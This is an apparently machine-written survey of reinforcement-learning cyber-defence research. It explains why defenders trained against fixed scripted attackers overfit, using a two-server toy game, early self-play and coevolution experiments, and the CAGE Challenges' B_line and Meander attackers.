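# Scripted and learned opponents in reinforcement-learning cyber environments

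## What a fixed opponent does to a learning agent

Research on autonomous cyber defence builds software agents that monitor a computer network and respond to intrusions without waiting for a human operator. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This trial and error would be dangerous on a working network, so the agents train in a simulator. The simulator also needs an intruder, which researchers have usually written by hand as a fixed set of rules. A defender that always trains against the same rules may learn to beat them without learning to protect the network more generally.

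### A simulated intrusion as a game

In such a simulation, the attacker is called the red agent and the defender is called the blue agent. Some simulators add green agents, which represent ordinary users. At each discrete time step, the blue agent observes the network, picks an action and receives a reward.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes the usual set-up. The defender observes a list of numbers, such as one bit per host (a machine on the network) showing whether the monitoring tools have detected a compromise. Its actions are high-level commands such as scan, deny or restore. A typical reward scheme subtracts 2 when the attacker holds a host, subtracts 1 when the defender restores one, and adds 0.1 when the defender leaves the network alone. The defender therefore scores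 best by keeping the attacker out while rarely using disruptive actions.

An episode is one complete run, often of a fixed number of steps. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule, commonly a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. A common training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gathers a batch of experience, changes the network by a limited amount, and repeats.

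The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A network defender never sees the whole state, however. *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), points out that an attacker may hold stolen credentials or a foothold that no sensor reports. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to infer the hidden part of the state from what it has seen so far.

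### The opponent inside the environment

An MDP has only one decision-maker, and everything else is part of the environment. For a blue agent, that includes the attacker. Hicks and colleagues draw the same boundary and report that cyber environments have converged on "fixed-strategy adversaries". *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) includes the attacker in the notation by writing the transition probabilities as T(s′ | s, a, c), where c is the red agent's program code.

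The algebra is short. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, set it out for games in general. Let a be the defender's action, b the attacker's action, and σ(b | s) the probability that the fixed attacker chooses b in state s. Averaging over the attacker's choices gives

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

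r_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

The left-hand side no longer contains the attacker's action b, so the result is an ordinary MDP with one decision-maker, and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it. Its optimal policy is the best response to σ, meaning the policy that scores highest against that opponent. If σ gives an attacker move zero probability, that move has zero weight in both sums, so its consequences cannot influence what the defender learns.

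A defender trained against several scripted attackers still learns a best response, but to the mixture of scripts instead of a single one. If the simulator draws one attacker from a pool at the start of each episode, the attacker's identity becomes part of the hidden state. A defender with a full memory can work out from the attacker's behaviour which one it is probably facing.

McDonald (2023) argues in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, a thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, that there is no reason to think a hand-written opponent plays optimally, so the learner will almost certainly come to rely on its mistakes. Hicks and colleagues likewise expect simplistic or predictable red agents to produce brittle defenders, though this is their judgement as practitioners and they report no experiment on it. They also see a reason to begin with simple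 attackers, because a researcher who starts with a full-scale network and a changing threat will find it very hard to tell why training has failed.

Assuming a fixed opponent is common. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not effectively address changes in the task over time and 13 addressed them only partly. The most frequent gap was a failure to account for changes in other actors' behaviour, for example by assuming a fixed attacker. The sample covers malware, intrusion detection and web security as well as network defence, and it excludes multi-agent systems, where learning opponents would be expected. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of all cyber-defence research that relies on scripted opponents.

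### Two servers and one guard

A small game shows the drawback of training against a fixed opponent. A network has two servers, A worth 10 and B worth 6. The defender chooses one to guard, and at the same moment the attacker chooses one to strike. If the struck server is unguarded, the defender loses its value.

Suppose the scripted attacker always strikes server A. In the formulas above, guarding A earns 0 and guarding B earns −10, so the defender learns to always guard A and loses nothing against this attacker. The probability of an attack on B is zero, so training would produce the same policy however many points B was worth. If an attacker then switches to B, it takes 6 points every time.

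A defender can limit its loss by choosing at random whether to guard A or B. If it guards A with probability p, it loses 10(1 − p) on average when A is attacked and 6p when B is attacked. Both losses equal 3.75 at p = 0.625. Any other p makes one of them larger, so 3.75 is the smallest average loss the defender can guarantee.

| Defender's policy | Loss if A is struck | Loss if B is struck | Worst case | Exploitability |
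|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Always guard B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Guard A with probability 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

The guaranteed result, a reward of −3.75, is the minmax value of the game. If the attacker strikes A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625, the defender loses 3.75 on average whichever server it guards. The two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium strategies and minmax strategies are the same.

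Exploitability measures how far a policy's worst case falls short of a reference value, which here, as for McDonald, is the minmax value. The specialist that always guards A has a worst case of −6, so its exploitability is 6 − 3.75 = 2.25. Other papers define exploitability differently. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages both players' shortfalls, which gives 3 for the pairing of the script with the specialist. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the largest gain either player could get by switching, which gives 6, or 0.6 after payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the same specialist and script get different scores under these definitions, exploitability scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

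Against the script, the robust defender loses 3.75 and the specialist loses nothing. If attackers never reacted to the defender, the specialist would remain the better choice as long as fewer than 62.5% of attacks went to B. The case for the robust policy therefore depends on how attackers behave. Against the specialist, an attacker that can find out which server is unguarded will attack B every time.

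Randomizing the script does not remove the problem. If the script strikes A four times in five, guarding A loses 1.2 on average and guarding B loses 8, so the best response is still "always guard A", with the same worst case of 6. This happens because every MDP has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, as *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) explains. In many games between two sides, however, any predictable policy loses to an opponent who has worked it out. Even training against the equilibrium attacker would not reliably produce the 0.625 mixture, because the defender loses 3.75 on average whichever target it guards and so has no incentive to settle on that mixture.

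Littman also ran an early test of the effect on a toy version of football, with two players on a grid of 20 squares. One agent used Q-learning, a basic method for MDPs, and trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-built player. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the agent won none of 5,500 games. A second agent trained against the same random opponent using minimax-Q, a method that plans for the opponent's most damaging reply. It won 48.1% of its games against the hand-built player and 35.0% against a challenger trained to beat it. Caution again made the agent slower to win, and it finished 6,500 games against the random opponent in the time the Q-learning agent finished 11,300.

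The zero should be interpreted with caution, because Littman attributed it largely to Q-learning's search for policies without randomness, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. The random opponent also gave minimax-Q varied experience, since it tried every move sooner or later. A script that never touches server B would not provide that range. The milder form of the effect also appears in network simulators. In one test by McFadden and colleagues, where 0 is a perfect score, a defender scored −19.0 against the scripted attacker it had trained on and −104.1 against another.

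On a realistic network nobody can compute a defender's worst case exactly. Researchers usually estimate it by freezing the defender, treating it as part of the environment, and training an attacker against it. Timbers and colleagues tested this idea on games where the true exploitability was known. In small games the trained opponent found between 86% and nearly 100% of the exploitability, but in a large poker game, against a player that always calls, it found only 69%. Damage by a trained attacker proves that the defender has a weakness, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker trained badly. Timbers and colleagues also note that the effort needed to find a weakness matters, and exploitability doesn't measure it, because a strong chess program that loses to one obscure line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

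### When both sides learn

The obvious remedy is to let the attacker learn as well, but this breaks the stationarity assumption that made the problem tractable. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) states that if the other agents are not learning, the environment is stationary and single-agent methods suffice, but if they adapt, the learning target moves. In the notation above, σ changes during training, and P_σ and r_σ change with it, so the agent's earlier experience no longer matches the current environment.

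In the two-server example, the attacker strikes A, so the defender learns to guard A. The attacker then moves to B and takes 6, until the defender learns to guard B. That leaves A open, so the attacker returns to A and takes 10, until the defender goes back to guarding A. Each change was a best response, but neither side is any stronger. McDonald calls this a strategic cycle and illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that has moved on to scissors forgets how to beat its earlier opponents.

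*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this cycling occurs across a broad family of learning methods, in which each player favours whatever would have done best so far, with a penalty that keeps its choices spread out. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the available actions, such as the two-server game, play never settles, and from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The average of play over time does approach equilibrium. Fictitious play uses this kind of averaging by training each new policy against a mixture of the opponent's past ones, while double-oracle methods build up a pool of policies and solve for the equilibrium among them. The proof concerns an idealised, continuous form of learning in games with known payoffs, so it shows that nothing in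 general prevents two neural networks in a network simulator from cycling, but not that they must.

Joint training sometimes works well anyway. Littman trained two Q-learners against each other, and the resulting agent won 76.3% of its games against the hand-built player, a result he attributed to luck. It too won no games against a challenger trained to beat it.

Real attackers also acquire new techniques. Earlier methods exclude this by holding the attacker's capabilities fixed, but *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses it.

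### Scripted, learned and adaptive opponents

Whether an opponent changes during training is a separate question from how it was made. A scripted opponent follows rules that a person wrote and that training does not alter, but it can still react to events. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move in a repeated game. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as stationary because its rule never changes. A comparable script for the two servers would attack whichever one was unguarded in the previous round. It beats the defender that always guards A, but a defender that remembers its own last move can learn to alternate between the servers and then lose nothing to this script. An attacker that anticipated the alternation would take 6 and 10 in turn, an average of 8, so the defender trained on the reactive script ends up more exploitable than the one trained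 on the simple script.

A learned opponent learns its policy by training against the other side. Once that policy is frozen, the opponent is part of the environment, and a defender can overfit to it just as it can to a script. Suppose an attacker trains against the specialist and learns to strike B every time. A new defender trained against that frozen attacker will always guard B, and will lose 10 to the original script.

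An adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to the other side, either during play or by retraining. The reactive script above is adaptive only in the first sense, and ordinary reinforcement learning can still solve it, given enough memory. An attacker that retrains whenever the defender changes replaces its own decision rule, which makes the environment non-stationary. What an experiment measures then depends on which side trains last. If an attacker trains against a frozen defender, its success estimates that defender's exploitability. If the defender can then retrain, the experiment measures how well the training process keeps up with a changing attacker. A defender could do well on that measure while each of its frozen versions remains easy to beat.

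## Static opponents and the first self-play, 2017 to 2022

As early as 2017, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in a Cyber Security Simulation*, by Elderman, Pater and colleagues, introduced a small network game in which attackers and defenders learned at the same time, and matched several learning methods against one another. A later experiment, described below, used a version of the same game to train agents first against fixed rules and then against each other.

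### Two learners on four nodes

The network has four nodes arranged in a diamond. The attacker starts on its own computer at one corner and tries to reach the data stored at the opposite corner. It must first take one of the two nodes in between. Each node has a detection value and ten defence values, one for each type of attack. All values are between 0 and 10.

In each step, the attacker chooses a neighbouring node and an attack type, and raises the attack value for that type on that node by 1. At the same time, the defender raises one defence or detection value by 1. If the attack value exceeds the matching defence value, the attacker takes the node. Otherwise the attack fails, and the defender catches the attacker with a probability of 10% per point of detection. The winner receives 100 and the loser −100. Neither side can see the other's values.

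Most defence values start at 2, but each of the defender's three nodes has one flaw, a defence value of 0. An attacker that has learned where the flaws are can win in two moves. If the defender uses its first move on the flaw in the data node, the attacker's second move fails and may be detected.

Elderman and colleagues paired six kinds of attacker with eight kinds of defender and ran each pairing ten times for 20,000 games. One attacker and one defender chose their moves at random. Four methods on each side used Monte Carlo learning, which keeps an estimated value Q for every move. After each game it shifts the estimates of the moves it played towards the result R:

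Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

With α = 0.05, a typical setting in these experiments, a result keeps about 36% of its weight after 20 more updates, so the estimates mostly reflect the opponent's recent behaviour. The four methods differ in how they explore. The ε-greedy method usually plays the move with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, while Softmax gives every move some chance, which rises with the move's estimate. Both sides also tried Q-learning, and two of the defenders used neural networks, one of which was a simple linear network.

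The scores below are averages over all games, where 1 means the defender won every game and −1 means the attacker did.

| Defender | Random attacker | ε-greedy attacker | Softmax attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| ε-greedy | 0.97 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Softmax | 0.95 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Neural network | 0.93 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Linear network | 0.93 | −0.87 | −0.94 |

The random attacker was a poor test of a defender. Most attacks need three hits on the same value to succeed, and a random attacker seldom manages that. Even a random defender won 96% of its games against it, so learning could add little. The linear network did as well as competing methods against this attacker, but it lost almost every game against the four attackers that used Monte Carlo learning. It won slightly more than half its games against the Q-learning attacker.

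Softmax had the best average as both attacker and defender, though its lead over the other Monte Carlo methods was small. The Softmax defender's average of 0.16 depends on the random attacker. Against the five learning attackers alone, it averaged 0, which means it won half its games.

The neural networks did worst among the learning defenders, even though they were the only ones that took the current defence values as input. Elderman and colleagues attribute this to slow adaptation in a changing environment. When both sides used ε-greedy, the win rate fluctuated throughout the run, and neither agent kept a good score for long. Discounted UCB, which is designed for changing environments, did no better than plain UCB.

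All these scores come from agents that were still learning, so they show which method kept up best with a changing opponent. Elderman and colleagues did not freeze any of their agents and test them against new opponents.

### The same game against fixed and learning opponents

*Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) extended this game and trained agents in it under both conditions. Hammar and Stadler reduced the number of attack types to four and let the values range from 0 to 9. Each node has four attack attributes, which only the attacker sees, and four defence attributes plus a detection attribute, which the defender sees. They also added reconnaissance, so the attacker starts without knowing the layout or the weak points and can use a move to reveal a node's defences. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1.

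They studied three starting positions:

- In scenario 1 the defences are strong and detection is weak, but every node has one vulnerability, meaning a defence attribute of 0 or 1.
- Scenario 2 is similar, except that only one of the two intermediate nodes has a vulnerability.
- In scenario 3 both the defences and detection are weak.

The two fixed opponents each follow a short rule. DefendMinimal raises the lowest defence value anywhere on the network, regardless of where the attacker is. AttackMaximal raises the highest attack value among the nodes visible to the attacker. Both break ties at random. All attack values start at zero, so AttackMaximal chooses its first attack at random, then repeats it because that attack now has the highest value.

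Each training run lasted 10,000 iterations of 2,000 game rounds, and Hammar and Stadler repeated it with five random seeds. They compared PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, and with their own variant of PPO, which first chooses one of 4 nodes and then one of 5 kinds of move, instead of choosing from all 20 combinations at once. This variant did best in every scenario against the fixed opponents.

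Against DefendMinimal, the attackers settled on a policy after about 500 iterations. They scanned a neighbouring node, exploited the weakness they found, and repeated this on the target. Against AttackMaximal, the defenders also settled quickly. They hardened the target node, patched known vulnerabilities, and used the script's pattern to defend the place it was likely to attack next. The attackers' policies had no randomness and the defenders' had very little, which fits Littman's point that a fixed opponent gives a learner no reason to be unpredictable.

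Hammar and Stadler then trained both sides at once. They expected each agent to overfit to its current opponent, so they trained against an opponent pool. Every 50 iterations they added copies of the current policies to the pool, and they drew opponents from it with probability one half. Each agent therefore had to keep doing reasonably well against older opponents as well as the newest one.

In scenarios 1 and 2, the policies settled after roughly 1,000 iterations. In scenario 3, the attacker's win rate swung back and forth despite the pool, and the swings grew as training went on. One possible cause is that weak defences everywhere gave the attacker many routes of similar value, so it could switch whenever the defender blocked one, much as in the two-server game. Hammar and Stadler did not test this explanation.

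The policies that did settle were highly random, giving several moves a substantial probability in the same situation. After inspecting the policies, Hammar and Stadler concluded that predictable policies work against static opponents but fail against adaptive ones, and they called the self-play policies more general. They did not test the defender trained on AttackMaximal and the self-play defender against the same unfamiliar attacker, so the experiment shows that the two kinds of training lead to different behaviour but does not measure how much the difference improves safety. Their later work turned to fictitious play and equilibrium strategies.

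### Attackers on networks that barely respond

Much of the other work in these years trained only attackers, for automated penetration testing, in which a program looks for ways into a network so that its owner can close them. Network Attack Simulator (NASim) has no active defender, and the network's configuration does not change, however noisily the attacker behaves.

In 2021, Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator of an intrusion into a company network. The attacker can exploit a weakness on a machine it controls or on another machine, or use stolen credentials to connect to a new machine. The defence consists mostly of "static network configurations, access control rules, and vulnerability placement" (*Unveiling the Black Box*, 2025).

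*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes CyberBattleSim's optional defender. The defender picks a machine at random and tries to re-image it (restore it to a clean state). The attempt succeeds with a preset probability, and a limit on downtime prevents the defender from taking the whole network offline. The defender doesn't learn, and its choice of machine doesn't depend on the attacker's actions.

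An attacker trained against this defender may learn to cope with occasionally losing machines. It gains nothing from stealth, because a careful intruder loses machines as often as a careless one. *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the first release an attacker kept the points it had earned on a machine even after the defender re-imaged it, and that the attackers included in that release had trained by Q-learning with no defender present. A high score in such a setting is evidence that the attacker can find its way through a vulnerable network, but little evidence of how it would fare against resistance.

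### A trained defender in CyberBattleSim

Kunz and colleagues added a learning defender to CyberBattleSim. It can re-image a machine, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. Its reward is the negative of the attacker's latest reward. It must also keep at least 60% of the network available. If availability falls below that level, the defender loses 5,000 points and the episode ends. Unlike a real defender, it can see which machines the attacker has infected. Kunz and colleagues trained agents for 300,000 steps on a ten-node network, using PPO and a related algorithm, A2C.

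Their first attempt at joint training failed to produce a competent attacker. The attacker earned only 6 points in a 2,000-step episode, and it earned the same 6 points when they removed the defender, so its low score was not evidence of a strong defence. An attacker that moved at random had collected 61 points in 140 steps.

The attacker had never learned to attack. Early in training, the defender kept shutting down too much of the network, which ended the episode before the attacker got far. By the time the defender had learned to avoid this, it was good enough to lock the attacker out. Kunz and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the penalty for excessive shutdowns but letting the episode continue. Their test of the attacker without the defender is useful because a low attacker score can come from either a strong defender or a weak attacker.

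The trained agents then played against each other without further learning. The table gives the attacker's average score and its 95% confidence interval. Lower scores are better for the defender.

| Attacker | Defender | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | None | 320.6 ± 34.1 |
| A2C, trained alone | PPO, trained against a random attacker | 127.1 ± 52.1 |
| A2C, trained alone | PPO, trained jointly | 98.5 ± 22.6 |
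| PPO, trained alone | None | 320.2 ± 31.5 |
| PPO, trained alone | PPO, trained jointly | 137.8 ± 51.7 |
| PPO, trained jointly | PPO, trained jointly | 96.4 ± 17.4 |

Each defender cut the A2C attacker's score by at least 60%, partly because the attacker had trained without a defender and couldn't adapt during the test. Kunz and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from training jointly with a capable attacker. Their figures point that way, but 98.5 and 127.1 are too close to settle it, because the jointly trained defender's confidence interval lies entirely inside the other defender's.

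The results for attackers are harder to interpret. On a network with no defender, the jointly trained attacker scores 309.7 in one of the paper's tables and 117.9 in another. If 309.7 is right, it does about as well there as an attacker trained alone, but if 117.9 is right, joint training made it much worse at attacking an undefended network. Kunz and colleagues say that the benefit of joint training for attackers is unclear.

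They also mention early results from training defenders against attackers that had already been trained. A defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that kind of attacker and poorly against an A2C attacker. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the result holds up, replacing a script with a single learned attacker does not prevent over-specialisation.

### Coevolving attacks and defences

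Researchers in evolutionary computation had been working on the same problem. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions and builds the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. Competitive coevolution uses two populations, here attacks and defences, and each candidate's score depends on the opponents it meets.

RIVALS is a coevolutionary framework from a group at MIT. *Investigating Coevolutionary Archive Based Genetic Algorithms on Cyber Defense Networks* (Garcia, Lugo and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes it more fully. RIVALS represents each attack or defence as a list of integers. A grammar written by the researchers turns the list into an executable strategy, for example which servers to disable and for how long. The simulator runs attacks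 against defences and scores both. The algorithm then selects, mutates and recombines the attackers, and afterwards does the same for the defenders against the updated attackers. Both sides can evolve only strategies that the grammar can express.

The choice of matches affects how many simulations are needed and how reliable the scores are. With 50 attacks and 50 defences, playing every attack against every defence takes 2,500 simulations per generation. Giving each candidate a single opponent takes only 50, but the scores then depend heavily on which opponent each candidate gets. Researchers also have to decide how to combine the results. Ranking defences by their average result favours those that suit the current mix of attacks, while ranking them by their worst result favours cautious ones.

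O'Reilly and colleagues list four ways in which coevolution goes wrong:

- Disengagement occurs when one side is so weak or so strong that the other has nothing to learn from it. The jointly trained attacker that earned 6 points in CyberBattleSim is a clear case.
- Cycling is the endless switching seen in the two-server game.
- Overspecialisation occurs when a candidate learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest.
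- Forgetting occurs when a population loses the ability to beat an opponent it could once handle.

A common remedy is to keep an archive of earlier candidates as opponents, like Hammar and Stadler's opponent pool. RIVALS also has a component called ESTABLO that chooses a winner at the end. Scores from different generations are not comparable because they come from different sets of opponents, so ESTABLO collects candidates from many runs and plays all the selected attacks against all the selected defences.

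The group applied RIVALS to denial-of-service attacks, network scanning and the spread of malware. In the malware study, the defender placed important devices and monitoring equipment in a network divided into isolated segments, and the attacker chose the strength, length and number of its attacks. The algorithm found strong attack patterns that the researchers had not identified beforehand, and layouts that kept delays small under those attacks. Only the denial-of-service study allowed strategies to adapt during an attack.

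*Analyzing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Coevolution in Cybersecurity Simulations* (Turner, 2022) compared coevolution with reinforcement learning on both sides. Turner treated each population as a mixed strategy, meaning a set of fixed strategies with a probability for each. In the two-server game, a population of eight defenders in which five always guard A and three always guard B would represent the equilibrium strategy, even though no individual defender acts randomly. Turner found that the evolutionary methods were more robust to badly chosen settings, such as a learning rate that is too high. Because the best possible score in such a simulation is unknown, Turner suggested using coevolution as a benchmark when tuning reinforcement-learning agents.

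Shashkov and colleagues, including Hemberg and O'Reilly from the RIVALS group, compared the two approaches in CyberBattleSim. They added a defender that re-images machines of its choice and changed the rewards so that the attacker loses whatever it had earned on a re-imaged machine. On their six-node network, the attacker had 1,542 possible actions and the defender had 7. Each method trained an attacker and a defender together for 24 hours, running 64 episodes per iteration. The researchers then played every attacker against every defender 100 times.

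A2C, a pure reinforcement learning method, produced the best attackers, but a hybrid that alternated A2C with an evolutionary method produced the best defenders. In a simpler game that Shashkov and colleagues built for the same study, no attacker beat all the defenders and no defender stopped all the attackers, so a ranking based on one opponent could have changed with a different opponent.

### Beliefs about learning on both sides

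By 2022 researchers in this area generally expected a defender to become stronger if its attacker also learned. Hammar and Stadler wrote that self-play hardens a defence. Kunz and colleagues recommended training defenders either against strong, already trained attackers or alongside attackers that were still learning. *Automated Cyber Defence*, a 2023 review of the field by Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, likewise treats automated attackers mainly as a way to test and strengthen defenders.

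Researchers also knew that joint training was unreliable. Every group that examined the course of training had seen fluctuation, a stalled opponent or both, and opponent pools and archives reduced these problems without removing them. Hemberg, Moskal and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, still found that coevolution made performance fluctuate on both sides, while training one side alone gave higher peaks that lasted longer. Higher peaks are to be expected against an opponent that never responds, so they do not show that the resulting agent is better.

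There was still little evidence that training against a fixed opponent produces brittle defenders. It consisted mainly of the predictable policies that Hammar and Stadler observed and the remark by Kunz and colleagues about PPO and A2C attackers. None of their experiments, nor Elderman's, measured exploitability by training a new attacker against a finished defender. Each group also used its own network and scoring, so their results were not directly comparable. From 2021, the CAGE Challenges provided a common benchmark with scripted attackers.

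## The scripted attackers of the CAGE Challenges, 2021 to 2024

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges gave researchers a common network, scoring rule and set of attackers. The organiser is TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It launched the first challenge in August 2021, the second in April 2022, the third, about drones, that September, and the fourth in February 2024. Teams submitted blue agents to defend against red agents supplied by the organisers.

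### A benchmark that includes its attackers

All four challenges run on CybORG, an open-source simulator that *CybORG* (2021) introduced. The defender learns and the attacker is fixed, the reverse of the arrangement in CyberBattleSim. The Australian government's Defence Science and Technology Group released the second challenge with red agents to test against and an example blue agent. A team that wanted a learned attacker had to build its own. The organisers scored every entry against their own scripts, so beating a learned attacker did not count towards a team's leaderboard score.

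The second challenge, CAGE 2, became the standard test. By October 2024, researchers had evaluated more than 30 methods on it (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, 2024). The third challenge attracted less follow-up work. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) used CAGE 2 instead because its network layout stays the same and hand-written rules had produced the best entries in the third challenge. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) still used CAGE 2's two attackers.

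### B_line and Meander

The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines in three subnets (separate sections of the network). The first subnet holds five user machines. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which a factory depends on. The attacker starts with root access (full administrator control) on a user machine called User0, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine.

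To take another machine, the attacker scans the subnet for hosts, scans one host for services, exploits a weakness in a service, and escalates its access to root. On the operational server it can then use Impact, which disrupts the factory's work. The defender has 145 possible actions. It can analyse a machine, place a decoy service on it, remove an intruder that does not yet have root access, or restore the machine to a clean state, which removes even an intruder with root access.

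Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organisers' own analysis of CAGE 2, give the reward at each step as

r = −0.1(H − 1) − S − R − 10I

H is the number of hosts and S the number of servers on which the attacker has root access. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from H because the attacker always controls User0, so the best possible score is 0.

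B_line has the network layout built in and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, a copy of a developer guide from the Alan Turing Institute, traces the route:

1. B_line takes one of the user machines numbered 1 to 4.
2. From User1 or User2 it moves to enterprise server 1, and from User3 or User4 to enterprise server 0.
3. It then takes enterprise server 2, which can reach the operational server.
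4. It takes the operational server and begins to disrupt it.

An attacker normally has to scan services, run an exploit and escalate privileges on each of these four machines, which takes about 12 actions plus the subnet scans. B_line never touches the three operational hosts, so a defender trained only against B_line gets no practice protecting them.

Meander starts without the network's layout. At each step it takes the first available action in a fixed order of priority: disrupt the server, scan a subnet, scan a host, escalate, exploit. Among equal options, it picks the one that became available first. Because scanning and escalating both rank above exploiting, Meander scans every host it has found before it attacks any of them, and gains root access on one host before it breaks into the next. It works through a whole subnet this way before it moves on.

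A third script, Sleep, does nothing. It tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone, and almost every entry scored a perfect 0 against it.

Both attacking scripts respond to events, since an eviction changes which actions are available, but their rules never change. Kiely and colleagues note that B_line keeps attempting its planned route, which makes decoys effective. The defender needs one step to set up a decoy, and the attacker usually needs at least two to discover that the service is fake. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, 2025) found that decoys block up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker root access directly.

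### The case for scripted attackers

A fixed attacker provides a common reference for comparing results across laboratories and years, which coevolution does not. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) could compare its new defender with the leaderboard scores of the 2022 winner because both faced the same attackers. The simulator also has to stay the same. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in the original version of CAGE 2 the defender sometimes failed to see a successful exploit. Such a bug can affect which strategies a defender learns, so scores from the corrected version are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

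A scripted attacker also needs no training. Hammar and colleagues report that the winning CAGE 2 defender took about 2,000 minutes to train. A learned attacker would be a second agent to train and tune, and it might never become competent, as happened with Kunz and colleagues' attacker in CyberBattleSim. Scripts can still be strong attackers. B_line follows a near-optimal route using knowledge that a real intruder would rarely have at the start, and an attacker that learned from scratch would have to discover that route.

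Researchers can also read a script, which makes a defender's behaviour easier to explain. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) graphed the actions of both attackers and used the graphs to design their defender. The graphs showed B_line going deep into the network and Meander spreading across it. If a defender's score drops after a change to its training, a researcher using a fixed script knows that the attacker did not improve.

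The mathematical argument for scripted attackers is that they give the learning problem a stable solution. Hammar and colleagues prove that CAGE 2 has an optimal defender strategy that needs no randomness. The proof assumes that the attacker's strategy is drawn from a fixed probability distribution, such as an even chance of B_line or Meander. They also built a defender that searches through possible futures before each action, and proved that its choices approach the optimum as search time grows. With 15 seconds of search per action, it averaged −14.4 over 100 steps against an even mix of the two attackers. The 2022 winner averaged −15.3, but the spread between runs was too large to establish a difference.

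The proof would no longer apply if the attacker adapted to the defender. A fixed attacker doesn't guarantee that the defender learns well. Five CAGE 2 entries each trained a single policy with PPO against the same scripts, but their average losses over 100 steps against B_line ranged from about 17 to 54 points.

### What won CAGE 2

A team from Cardiff University won. Its agent combines PPO with a hierarchy, in which a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a specialist trained against that attacker. Team Mindrake had won the first challenge with a similar design.

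Kiely and colleagues divided the 18 entries into four classes:

- Six single-agent entries used one learned policy against every attacker.
- Six hierarchical entries used a selector and several specialists.
- Five ensembles let a group of trained policies vote on each action.
- One entry used tree search with no neural network. It scored lowest and was too slow to complete the evaluation.

The organisers ran each of the others against every script for 1,000 episodes at each length (30, 50 and 100 steps). The table shows the best and worst entry in each of the three learning classes by total score across these trials. The figures are the midpoints of the published 95% confidence intervals for 100-step episodes.

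| Class | Entry | Against B_line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Best | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Hierarchical | Worst | −17.4 | −57.7 |
| Ensemble | Best | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| Ensemble | Worst | −24.0 | −67.9 |
| Single-agent | Best | −19.6 | −18.7 |
| Single-agent | Worst | −54.0 | −28.7 |

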